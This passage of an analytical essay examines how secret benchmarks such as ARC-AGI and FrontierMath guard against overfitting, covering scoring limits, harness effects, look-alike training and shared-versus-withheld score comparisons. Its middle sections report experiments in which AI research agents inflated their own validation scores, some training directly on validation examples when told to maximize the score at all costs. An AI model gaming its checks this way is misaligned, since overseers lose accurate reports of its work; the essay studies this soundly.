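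The finding also applies less well to the small tests custodians now use for leading models. Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, but FrontierMath has a few hundred problems and ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private tasks. A custodian with so few questions has more reason than most Kaggle organisers to limit how many scores it gives out.

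### The ARC Prize Foundation's limits

The ARC Prize Foundation limits scoring in several ways, including by counting only one run per test instead of averaging several. This prevents a developer from asking for five runs and publishing the best. Averaging five runs would also prevent this and give a more precise score, but it would cost five times as much and send the questions to the developer's servers five times.

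Even with the single run, a developer can advertise the best of its model's results at different levels of reasoning effort. If five levels were equally good and their scores independent, the best score would on average be about 1.16 standard errors too high. For a model that solves 95% of 120 tasks, the standard error is 2 points, so the best score would be a little over 2 points too high. That is a small error, but the leading models on ARC-AGI-2 are also separated by small differences.

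No run may cost more than $10,000, or about $83 per task on a set of 120. The cap limits how many attempts a system can make at each puzzle before its answer is chosen by vote. It mainly makes scores easier to compare and keeps testing affordable for a small nonprofit. It does less to prevent overfitting, because a developer can choose between versions before the test begins, and each dollar buys more attempts as prices fall.

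The foundation's most relevant rule is that the test is "Not a Development Tool", and it tells providers not to expect continuous rounds of feedback that they can use to improve their models. Unlike ImageNet, it sets no numerical limit on scoring requests. This lets it refuse a request that looks like tuning, but outsiders can't tell when it has made an exception.

A developer that releases models often will still receive regular scores. The foundation has published ARC-AGI-2 results for at least four Claude models released between June and November 2026, though this is far less feedback than Baidu obtained. A count of tasks solved out of 120 has only 121 possible values, so each score contains at most about 7 bits of information, while a list of which tasks the model solved could contain up to 120. The foundation publishes individual task scores for its public tasks, where this does no harm.

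Unreleased models leave a more serious gap, since their scores can stay secret. A developer could have several candidates tested and release only the best one. Nothing suggests that this has happened, and the rule against using the test for development should discourage it. Readers could judge the risk better if the foundation published how many tests it has run for each developer.

### Separate questions for the final ranking

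Like Kaggle, the ARC Prize contests use separate tasks for the running standings and the final ranking, so a team that overfitted to the standings would not carry that advantage into the final. In 2025, 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, 120 semi-private tasks determined the running standings and another 120 private tasks the final ranking.

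One team's scores show how hard it is to detect overfitting from a single result. ARC Prize (2025) lists MindsAI, the third-placed team, at 12.64% on the private tasks but gives 15.42% in its description of the same system, without explaining the difference. Even if the higher figure came from the standings during the contest, chance could easily produce a 2.8-point drop between two sets of 120 tasks.

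A final test protects against repeated scoring only if it is not reused. A series of contests that began in 2020 used the same private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The organisers published scores after each contest, so later entrants could see which approaches had done well. Prizewinners in the recent contests also had to publish their code. A new team that starts from last year's winning program benefits from all the selection that produced it, even if the team has never submitted anything. Limiting the number of submissions per account does not prevent this.

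The 2025 winner of the ARC-AGI-2 contest, NVARC, likewise built on the method of a winning team from 2024. Most of what it inherited was probably real progress, since a good method for one set of puzzles should also help with another. Lucky selection also cannot explain the rise in the winning score from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. If 15,000 equally good entries at the 2025 level were scored on 120 tasks, the best score would on average be only about 15 points too high. Selection matters more when the leading scores are close together.

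### A developer that can test in private

These limits work because the custodian has to grade every attempt. A developer with its own copy of the questions and answers can grade its models itself, and nobody outside can count how often it does so. OpenAI has such a copy of most of FrontierMath.

During training, a developer regularly saves copies of a model, called checkpoints. It can run each checkpoint on the secret questions and keep the one that scores best. It can also use the test to compare two mixtures of training data or two ways of prompting the model, or to find the areas of mathematics where the model is weakest and buy more training material for them. None of this puts the secret questions into the training data, so a promise not to train on them does not prohibit it unless the promise also covers the use of scores.

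Selecting the highest-scoring checkpoint is likely to have a modest direct effect on the score. If 100 equally able checkpoints had a true rate of 35% and their scores were independent, the highest score on the 265 FrontierMath problems for which OpenAI has solutions would be about 7 percentage points too high. Checkpoints from the same training run are very similar, though, and if their scores had a correlation of 0.9, the excess would be just over 2 points.

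Using the test to guide development can have a larger effect, and that effect is harder to judge. If the scores lead the developer to a better training method, the model may really improve at mathematics, and the higher score is partly deserved. But if the developer concentrates on the kinds of problems in the test and neglects others, the score will overstate the model's general ability. Either way, the developer has had a research tool that its competitors lacked.

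OpenAI has denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 and o3. A similar promise for later models would be almost impossible to check, because scoring a model leaves no trace in it for an outsider to find. A written agreement could at least require the developer to record every run and let an auditor see the records. It would be safer for the custodian to keep the questions and do all the scoring itself, because it could then count the attempts.

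### AI agents that optimize against a score

AI agents now do much of this trial and error. An agent can write a training program, run it, look at the score and try again, hundreds of times without a break. Researchers can measure the overfitting by keeping a second data set for which the agent never sees a score.

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) studied agents on MLE-bench, a benchmark made from Kaggle contests. An agent builds many candidate solutions, compares them on validation data (data set aside for checking its own work) and submits one. The submission's score on the hidden test determines whether it would have won a medal. Toledo and colleagues varied how the agents searched, from always improving the best solution so far to evolving a population of solutions. Their best combination of search method and editing steps raised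 the medal rate on a smaller version of the benchmark from 39.6% to 47.7%.

The agents often had a better solution than the one they submitted. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that in these earlier experiments, choosing the final submission by its hidden test score would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. That is at least as much as the gain from the better search.

Part of this gap comes from luck, however, because a solution picked for having the highest hidden score among many will owe some of that score to chance. Even a perfect judge could not recover all 9 to 13 points without access to the hidden answers.

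*AIRA_2* gives two causes for the rest. Agents report their own validation scores and can find ways to raise them without improving the solution. They also use the same validation data to guide the search and to choose the final submission, so they overfit more the longer they search. Bugs that inflate scores add to the problem by making bad solutions look like breakthroughs.

One remedy is to let the harness do the validation. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) describes a version in which the harness, not the agent, uses MLE-bench's own scripts to split the data into training and validation sets. The researchers also tried giving the agent strict instructions for validating its work. The agent then chose slightly better submissions, but the best solution it produced was worse. The researchers suspect that the gap between the best solution and the chosen one grows as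 the candidates use more validation methods, since scores measured in different ways are hard to compare, but they have not tested this.

### How little an agent needs to know

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports much less overfitting when the harness controlled the validation data from the start. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus eight machine-learning tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and predicting income from census data. The agents could request a validation score for each model they trained but could not open the validation data. The researchers used a further hidden set to measure the true result. After up to several hundred attempts, the validation and hidden scores still moved closely together on all eight tasks.

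The researchers then tested a simplified form of the Ladder. After each attempt, the agent received a single bit instead of a score, showing only whether its new model had beaten its previous best. On all eight tasks, it did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw full scores.

One-bit feedback also allows a simple proof that overfitting is limited. Suppose an agent makes at most 50 attempts and the experiment stops after seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as one, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 attempts in about 14 million ways. The validation data can therefore lead the agent to at most N = 14 million different final models. With probability 1 − δ, the score of every one of them is within

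√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

of its true value, where n is the number of validation examples. Because N appears inside a logarithm, even 14 million possibilities do not widen the margin much. For 5,000 examples, the margin after the seventh improvement is 4.7 percentage points, once the allowed risk of error is divided among the seven improvements. On the five classification tasks, the actual gaps were between 0 and 1.9 points.

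For 120 questions, the same formula gives a margin of about 30 points. A custodian with a small test therefore cannot rely on this proof, though one-bit feedback would still reveal less than full scores. Such feedback might also satisfy a developer that wants to use a secret test during development. The custodian could keep the questions to itself, answer only "better" or "not better", and limit the number of requests. The experiments suggest that the developer would lose little by receiving only these answers, at least on tasks with large validation sets.

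Agents overfitted badly when Bertran and colleagues let them open the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs. Some trained directly on the validation examples. In 38 of the 102 cases where an agent set a new record, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden test result. The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy, in some cases by shrinking the validation set or adding wrong labels, so this rate is not an estimate of how often agents cheat in normal use.

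The contrast with MLE-bench suggests that control over the validation data matters more than the number of scores an agent sees. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the tasks and the measure of success, so this is only a likely explanation.

### How fast automated research uses up a final test

A hidden final test catches several problems in automated research, provided the agent cannot access it. The score falls below the validation score if the agent has trained on the validation data, exploited a bug in its own scoring program, or chosen a lucky result. The test does not reveal whether the model had memorized the hidden answers before the experiment, or whether both tests have the same faulty grading.

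Each look at the final test reduces its value. At ImageNet's limit of two submissions a week, a team would need almost ten years to see 1,000 scores. A laboratory with 1,000 agents working in parallel could request as many in a day. If it announced the highest score from 1,000 equally capable models on a 290-question test, that score would be about 9 points too high on average, assuming independent scores and a true success rate of 35%. With 10,000 questions, the excess would be about 1.5 points. If the agents also read one another's scores and build on them, the error can grow faster.

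A laboratory can make the test last longer by treating all its agents as one contestant with a single limit, and by using the final test only for results it plans to rely on. It can also screen results without using any final questions. Bertran and colleagues had a second agent write a short description of the method behind each record, then gave the description to a fresh agent that had the training data but not the validation data. The fresh agent should be able to reproduce a gain that came from a good method, but not one that came from the validation answers. With descriptions of up to 128 tokens, the check flagged all 38 overfitted results and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. It would probably miss overfitting if the underlying model had memorized the answers before the experiment, because the fresh agent would have memorized them too.

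## Training on questions that resemble the secret ones

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on questions that resemble the secret ones, even if no secret questions leak and the developer doesn't use the custodian's scores. This works when the secret questions are of the same kind as the published ones, because the developer can then produce many imitations of the published questions.

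### The loop on a grid puzzle

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 suit this method well. The model receives each puzzle as grids of digits from 0 to 9, and each digit stands for a colour. In this made-up example, the input is on the left and the output on the right:

```
3 0 0 0        3 3 3 3
0 0 0 0   →    0 0 0 0
0 6 0 0        0 6 6 6
```

The rule is that every coloured cell grows into a line running to the right edge. A real puzzle has a few such pairs, on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. A developer can turn one published puzzle into many:

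1. The model invents a variation, for example that the lines run upwards and stop when they meet another coloured cell. It writes the new rule as a short program.
2. The program draws four random inputs and computes their outputs. Three pairs serve as examples, and the fourth output is the answer.
3. The model attempts the puzzle, say, 16 times and writes out its reasoning each time.
4. A verifier compares each attempt with the answer, cell by cell, and discards the wrong ones.
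5. The developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct attempts and starts again. The improved model can solve harder variations, so the next round of puzzles can be harder too.

A model trained on puzzles that resemble the secret ones learns which rules the puzzle makers tend to use and how to recognise them, even though it never sees a secret puzzle. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, enough of this training can greatly reduce or even remove the need to work out anything new during the test.

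The number of training puzzles matters because a larger set covers more of the possible rules. As a rough illustration, suppose every rule combines two steps from a list of 100 basic operations, such as moving, mirroring or recolouring a shape. There are then 10,000 possible rules, and a million random puzzles would include each one about 100 times. A secret puzzle would have new shapes but almost certainly a familiar rule. With three steps there are a million rules, and the same million puzzles would cover about 63% of them. With four steps, they would cover only 1%. However, a model may not need to have seen the exact combination to solve a puzzle.

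Training on questions that resemble the secret ones requires new questions that are easy to produce and a reliable way to check the answers. Research mathematics is harder to imitate than grid puzzles because a newly invented research problem has no known answer to check against.

Training on questions that resemble the secret ones does not necessarily break any rule. NVARC, the Nvidia team that won the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, openly used generated puzzles. OpenAI trained o3 on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and the model scored 75.7% on the semi-private set (François Chollet, quoted in Willison 2024). The ARC Prize Foundation had published the training puzzles for that purpose.

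### Gemini 3 and the colour code

The foundation believes that heavy training on similar puzzles has affected scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its published evidence is a passage that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning during a test: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC or colours, yet the model matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC does.

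Chance is an unlikely explanation. Someone who knew ARC's ten colours but not their order would guess two of them correctly about once in 90 tries, and nothing in the prompt suggested colours. Gemini 3's training data must have included ARC puzzles or text about them.

That shows familiarity with the format, which is not surprising, because ARC-AGI-1 has been public since 2019 and the web contains its puzzles along with papers and programs about them. The public and secret puzzles use the same colour code, so the passage is not evidence of a leak. Ordinary web collection could have brought in the code, and a model could learn it from the published puzzles alone, so the passage also does not show that Google acted with intent or generated look-alike puzzles.

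ARC Prize (2025) wrote that it could not tell whether the training was incidental or intentional, and that it did not know precisely how much the training helped. But it also applied its conclusion to leading models in general, and one passage from one model is weak evidence for that.

The custodian could check this more directly by shuffling the digits in each puzzle, so that 3 no longer meant green. The puzzle's rule would still work if the same swap were made throughout. A large drop in the score would show that the model relied on the familiar format, but not how it had become familiar with it.

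### Secret games that differ from the public ones

The foundation concluded that future benchmarks would need secret questions that differ in kind from the published ones, and it applied this to ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. The test consists of small turn-based games, which the foundation calls environments. The model sees a 64-by-64 grid with up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. It receives no instructions, so it has to discover how the game works and what counts as winning.

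ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. That is more than four secret games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. The secret games are also harder, and their wider range of mechanics overlaps little with that of the public games. A developer that trains only on imitations of the public games will miss much of what the secret ones require.

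The designers also tried to keep the games different from one another. They checked whether a single program could solve two games and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games probably had too much in common. Each game has a four-character public name, because a descriptive name might give away the goal.

This kind of novelty is expensive. The foundation set up its own game studio and tested 414 candidate games on 486 people. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed.

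However, even if the secret games differ from the public set, a developer could have its model invent thousands of grid games with varied mechanics, some of which may be close to the secret ones. Games also have a built-in verifier, since the program detects when the player has won.

*ARC-AGI-3* calls this risk domain-specific overfitting. The foundation wants its official leaderboard to discount such gains "to the extent possible". It can refuse a system visibly built for the test, but discounting gains is difficult with closed models, such as those from Google or OpenAI, because the foundation cannot inspect their training data.

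### The harness experiment

People can also build knowledge of a test into the harness without changing the model. To demonstrate this, the foundation published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Partly for this reason, the foundation does not put public-set scores on its official leaderboard.

In a more realistic experiment before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built a harness that let the model use Python code to search and process its record of earlier moves. On a variant of a game called TR87, this harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

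The result on TR87 shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and use the controls well enough to win, given the right software. The foundation also concluded that harnesses built for familiar games do not work reliably on unfamiliar ones. These two games are odd evidence for that, because neither was among the three the researchers had worked with (ls20, ft09 and vc33). Unless the researchers knew another version of TR87, the 97.1% was a success on an unfamiliar game. The two results do show that the same harness can greatly improve the result on one game and make no difference on another.

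The foundation decided to give all models the same short prompt and to provide no tools of its own. It tells each model in the prompt that the model is playing a game and should win, and that its reply will carry over to the next turn.

### From below 1% to a perfect score

To score a model on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation takes each level the model finishes, divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. If the human needed 10 actions and the model 100, the model gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more. A model that finished every level but used about 1.4 times as many actions as the human on each would score only 50%.

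At launch, Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, with 0.50%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games to find out why two newer models had done no better. The models often noticed what a key did without working out the rule behind it. They also mistook new games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and wasted moves trying to play those. Sometimes a model won the first level with a mistaken theory, then failed the second because it kept that theory.

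GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, which still puzzled OpenAI. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI blamed the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action.

OpenAI reran Sol with two settings from its API. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarised older material when the record grew too long. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the score rose to 38.3%. This was probably on the public games, since Sol had scored 13.33% on those and OpenAI described the new score as triple the old one. If so, the score can't be compared with the 30.16% that Anthropic's Opus 5 had just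 scored on the harder semi-private games.

Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's complaint. He ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but considered general-purpose settings fair if every API user could use them and the tester reported them clearly. The foundation now reports one score from a standard harness and another from a provider adapter. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses the developer's compaction.

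| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal gives the standard scores for the three later models. The best score on the semi-private games rose from 0.50% to 100% in less than eight months. With the standard harness, no model in the table has scored above 81.2%.

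Mixing the two columns exaggerates the progress between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% and mentioned in a footnote that the scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gave Astra's comparable score as 62.7%. That is still a rise of 55 points in two months.

### Explanations for the rise

At least four things could have raised the scores, and secrecy deals with them very differently:

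| Explanation | What would have happened | Can secrecy rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model became better at learning unfamiliar tasks | No |
| Harness | Better software let the same model do more | Only software written for particular secret games |
| Look-alike training | The model practised on many similar games | No |
| Exposure | The secret games reached the training data | Yes for the fully private set. For the semi-private set, only if developers keep their promises |

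The harness clearly explains part of the rise. The same model, Astra, gained 37 points when the foundation switched from the standard harness to the adapter. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, far above its best score in the standard harness. Effort level affected its scores much less in the adapter, where they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% across six levels, than in the standard harness, where they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. OpenAI's draft announcement reported 98.6%, Astra's adapter score at maximum effort, while the published version reported the best result from the six levels.

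Other researchers obtained similar gains. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% in the foundation's harness. Second attempts at games Sol did badly on raised the score somewhat, and anyone designing a harness had access to the games. Even so, a gain this large without retraining suggests that the low scores in July greatly understated what Sol could do.

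Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where Sol had scored 7.78%, so the model itself must have changed. The recorded games suggest that it had become better at working out rules. Astra wrote short notes on objects, positions and mechanisms, and turned them into step-by-step plans. With a third harness that let it run code, it built software for individual games. In a maze game, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added others for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what it observed. The models that ARC Prize studied in May had rarely got that far.

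These records are good evidence that Astra was solving the games, but they do not show how it learned to. A model that had practised on thousands of invented grid games might have developed this kind of notation.

If the gain came mainly from practising on such games, Astra should have improved much less on unrelated tests. It improved a lot on some of them, but not on all. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, against Sol's 22.4%, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, against Sol's 18.1%. But on Artificial Analysis's broad Intelligence Index, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol scored 60.9.

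The evidence of training on questions that resemble those in ARC-AGI-3 is circumstantial. The method is well known, the format is public and the test is prestigious. OpenAI says in a footnote that the two settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but that statement is about the harness, not the training data.

Some models that do well on the older puzzles do very badly on the games. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize. The gap could mean that the model was trained on grid puzzles but not on games. It could also mean that the games require a long memory that a small model lacks, or that the harness held the model back, as it did with Sol.

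Exposure of the test games is the least likely explanation for Astra's score. OpenAI's servers had received semi-private games during tests of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but training on them would have broken a retention agreement. Any log of those tests would also have been incomplete, because a game, unlike a static puzzle, is sent one screen at a time, and a model must finish each level to receive the next. The earlier models scored below 8%, so they probably reached few of the later levels, which count most toward the score.

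This protection disappears once a model wins. After Astra's runs, almost every level of the semi-private games had passed through OpenAI's servers along with a successful way to play it. The scores of later OpenAI models therefore depend much more on whether the company deleted that record.

The recorded games could also help to detect exposure. A first-time player has to spend some moves learning how a game works, while a player who has memorized the solution does not. The foundation has estimated the fewest moves someone who already knows each game would need, and a model that matched those minimums from the first level would look suspicious. Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, but ARC Prize based that comparison on a typical first-time player, not on these minimums.

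Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%. Its system ran offline on games that no contestant had seen, which shows that a system can score well without exposure to the secret games. But Tufa Labs built the system for ARC-AGI-3, so the result also shows how much preparing for a known format can help, even when the secret games differ from the public ones.

### When practice counts as learning

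Some people would not call look-alike training an exploit, because a model that practises on a million invented games and then wins a game it has never seen has generalized from its training. Likewise, a pupil who works through hundreds of algebra exercises and then solves new ones has learned algebra rather than cheated.

The objection holds for tests of a skill that people want for its own sake. A developer that trains its model on many realistic programming tasks to do well on a secret coding test will probably produce a better programming assistant. A buyer can then rely on a high score, provided the training covers the range of work the buyer has in mind.

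It is less convincing for ARC, because hardly anyone needs a model to play these games. They are used to estimate how well a model copes with tasks it hasn't been prepared for, and practice changes what the score measures. *ARC-AGI-3* compares its intended test-taker to a person who walks into the testing centre knowing nothing about the format. A model that has practised might do as well on the games as that test-taker, but no better than before on other unfamiliar tasks. Its score would correctly predict success at new grid games but overstate its general ability to learn new things.

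The disagreement is therefore about how far the training carries over to other kinds of tasks, which a secret set of the same kind of games cannot measure. ARC Prize itself acknowledges that the gains are not only overfitting. In 2025 it wrote that reasoning models can adapt to tasks further from their training, and called this real progress. After Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, the foundation described the result as meaningful progress towards generalization but did not claim that the model had reached human-level general intelligence.

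A new format would give a better answer, at least for a short time, because a model finished before anyone outside the foundation knew the format cannot have practised on similar questions. ARC-AGI-3 did not fully meet this condition, because the foundation had released three preview games in July 2025, eight months before the launch. The preview helped the foundation find games that were too easy or dull, but it also gave developers time to prepare. Judging by the launch scores, few seem to have prepared successfully.

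According to Faisal, the foundation aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If it reveals nothing about the format beforehand and tests existing models on the first day, training on similar tasks cannot explain their scores.

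## Comparing scores on questions a developer has and has not seen

A new format can keep developers from practising for a future test, but it can't show whether a developer misused questions it already had. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, so they check for misuse mainly by comparing scores. If the custodian withheld some questions from the developer, it can score the same model separately on the shared and withheld questions. A model that learned from the shared questions should score higher on them than on the withheld ones.

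### The results for OpenAI's models

Epoch AI has published a comparison of three OpenAI models' scores on FrontierMath problems that were withheld from OpenAI and problems that were not. OpenAI has neither the questions nor the solutions for the withheld Tier 4 problems, but it has the questions for the withheld problems in Tiers 1–3 and lacks only the solutions.

| Model | Tier | Shared problems solved | Withheld problems solved | Gap (shared minus withheld) | p-value |
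|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 points | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 points | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 points | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | +10 points | 0.22 |

Epoch AI published percentages for GPT-5.4 Pro, and the counts are the whole numbers that fit them. For GPT-5 Pro, a problem counts as solved if the model got it right in at least one of the two runs.

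The p-values come from applying Fisher's exact test to these counts. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems. If the 48 problems were repeatedly split at random into groups of 28 and 20, then in 2.7% of the splits the 15 solved problems would be divided at least as unevenly as they actually were. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this figure is below 5%.

Epoch AI described neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps as statistically significant. Neither is significant under the exact test, although that test is cautious with small sets, and a common approximation gives a p-value of 0.03 for the Tier 4 gap. Epoch AI summed up GPT-5.2 Pro's result as "no evidence of over-fitting". That gap does pass the usual threshold for significance, but in the opposite direction from the one that misuse would produce. One such result among four comparisons is not very surprising, because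 if the four were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be about one in ten.

### What "no significant difference" can support

A gap can fail to reach significance because it does not exist or because the sets are too small to reveal it. The standard error of a gap between two sets of n₁ and n₂ questions is roughly

√(p(1−p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p is the overall share solved. To have an 80% chance of finding a real gap at the usual threshold, the gap must be about 2.8 times the standard error. For a model that solves about half the problems, that works out as follows:

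- With 237 shared and 53 withheld problems, the standard error is 7.6 points, so the check can reliably find a gap of about 21 points.
- With 28 shared and 20 withheld problems, the standard error is 14.6 points, and the gap has to be about 40 points.

The Tiers 1–3 result is good evidence against wholesale memorization. If GPT-5.4 Pro had memorized the answers to the 237 shared problems, it would have solved nearly all of them but still only 42% of the others. The check would almost certainly have detected the resulting gap of close to 58 points.

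The check is poor evidence against anything subtler, because it would miss a real advantage of 15 points about half the time. The 95% confidence interval for the measured gap runs from about −4 to +25 points, so the data are compatible with either no advantage or a large one. An advantage of 20 points on the shared problems would raise the total score on Tiers 1–3 by about 16 points. That is about twice the lead reported in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, where GPT-5.5 scored 51.7% on these tiers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.8%.

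If a developer used the problems to choose between checkpoints, its model's score might rise by 2 to 7 points, which would be even harder to detect. To reliably detect a 5-point gap between scores on shared and withheld problems, Epoch AI would need nearly 1,600 of each.

On Tiers 1–3, the check also cannot detect misuse that requires only the questions. A model trained on solutions that the developer had worked out or paid for would do equally well on both sets. Tier 4 avoids this weakness because Epoch AI withholds the questions too, but it has so few problems that the check can reveal only a very large gap.

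### Are the withheld problems easier?

All three models did better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI does not have. Access to a problem and its solution should not make a model worse at it, so the difference is most likely due to chance or to the withheld problems being easier.

A third possibility is that OpenAI kept the withheld questions when Epoch AI tested earlier models on OpenAI's servers. This is unlikely to explain the gap, because OpenAI had official solutions to the shared problems, whereas a log of those early tests would have contained mostly wrong answers to the withheld ones.

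The three results are also less independent than they look, because all the models were tested on the same 48 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that earlier models had solved. If a few of the withheld problems happen to be easy for language models, every strong model will solve them and the same gap will keep appearing.

Unequal difficulty can hide misuse. Suppose a model without special access would solve 20% of the shared problems and 60% of the withheld ones. If OpenAI's model solved 35% and 60%, access would have raised its score on the shared problems by 15 points, but it would still score 25 points lower on them than on the withheld ones. Epoch AI's statement that it found no evidence of overfitting would be true even though the model had overfit.

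Glazer had said Epoch AI would choose the original held-out problems at random. Random selection makes two sets equally hard on average, but sets of 28 and 20 problems can still differ considerably in difficulty.

Epoch AI has ratings that could help adjust for differences in difficulty in Tiers 1–3. The problems' writers scored each one from 1 to 5 for the background knowledge, precision and creativity it required. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that these ratings predicted Deep Think's results only weakly, with correlations of −0.22 for background, −0.24 for precision and −0.09 for creativity. Adjusting for them would therefore remove only a small part of any difference in difficulty. Other models' results would be a better guide to which problems are hard for AI.

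### Developers without access as a control

Google and Anthropic do not have OpenAI's copy of the problems. If their models also do better on the withheld set, OpenAI's access cannot be the reason. Subtracting their gap from OpenAI's leaves an estimate of what the access was worth:

benefit = (OpenAI's shared score − OpenAI's withheld score) − (control's shared score − control's withheld score).

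Google's AI co-mathematician would be a good control for GPT-5.4 Pro on Tier 4 because it solved a similar number of problems, 23 to GPT-5.4 Pro's 18. Similar totals matter because a model that solves almost nothing cannot show much of a gap.

Epoch AI has not published how many of the 23 problems Google's system solved were in each set, and a difference of two problems could make the result look suspicious. If the system solved 10 shared and 13 withheld problems, its gap was −29 points, almost the same as GPT-5.4 Pro's −30, and OpenAI's estimated benefit is about zero. If it solved 8 shared and 15 withheld problems, its gap was −46 points, and OpenAI's estimated benefit is 16 points.

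A control corrects for unequal difficulty but does not necessarily reduce the noise. If the two models got the same result on three-quarters of the problems, the corrected comparison would still need a gap of about 40 points. If they got the same result on nine in ten, it would need about 26 points. Averaging several control models would help a little more.

Epoch AI could do this calculation with results it already has, but the public cannot. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Epoch AI wrote that it had seen no statistically significant difference for OpenAI's models, but it didn't give figures for each one. For Google's model it gave only totals, 29% on Tiers 1–3 and 10% (five problems) on Tier 4. Epoch AI also reported that all models together had solved nine Tier 4 problems by then, and that GPT-5 Pro had solved eight of the nine, five of them withheld. From these figures, readers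 can conclude only that between one and five of the problems Deep Think solved on Tier 4 were withheld, and that range is too wide to use as a control.

Earlier tests must also not have exposed the control questions to the developer. Epoch AI sent every FrontierMath problem to Google's servers when it tested Deep Think, though it set the Gemini app not to store the conversations or use them for training.

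Without the split, outsiders can compare only total scores. Models from developers without access have sometimes beaten OpenAI's, which shows that a developer does not need the problems to do well. Google's AI co-mathematician had a higher total than GPT-5.4 Pro, although much of that came from the software around the model, since *AI co-mathematician* reports only 19% for the underlying Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the corrected Tier 4, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 88%, against about 75% for GPT-5.5 in the same harness and at maximum effort, according to The Decoder. But outsiders cannot tell from a total how much is due to ability and how much to access. GPT-5.5 might have scored 75% even without OpenAI's access to the problems, or that access might have raised its score from 65%.

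All the published splits date from before June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the benchmark's problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Faulty problems may have been more common in one set than the other, which would by itself have created a gap in scores. Epoch AI could recalculate the splits on the corrected problems.

For the newest models, there is almost no difference in scores left to measure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4. If that covers the whole private set of 41 problems, Astra missed only one problem, and therefore at most one of the withheld problems. The official solutions OpenAI has cannot explain Astra's success on the withheld problems. The remaining concern is what OpenAI's servers kept from earlier tests, which comparing scores cannot address.

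### ARC Prize's agreement ranges

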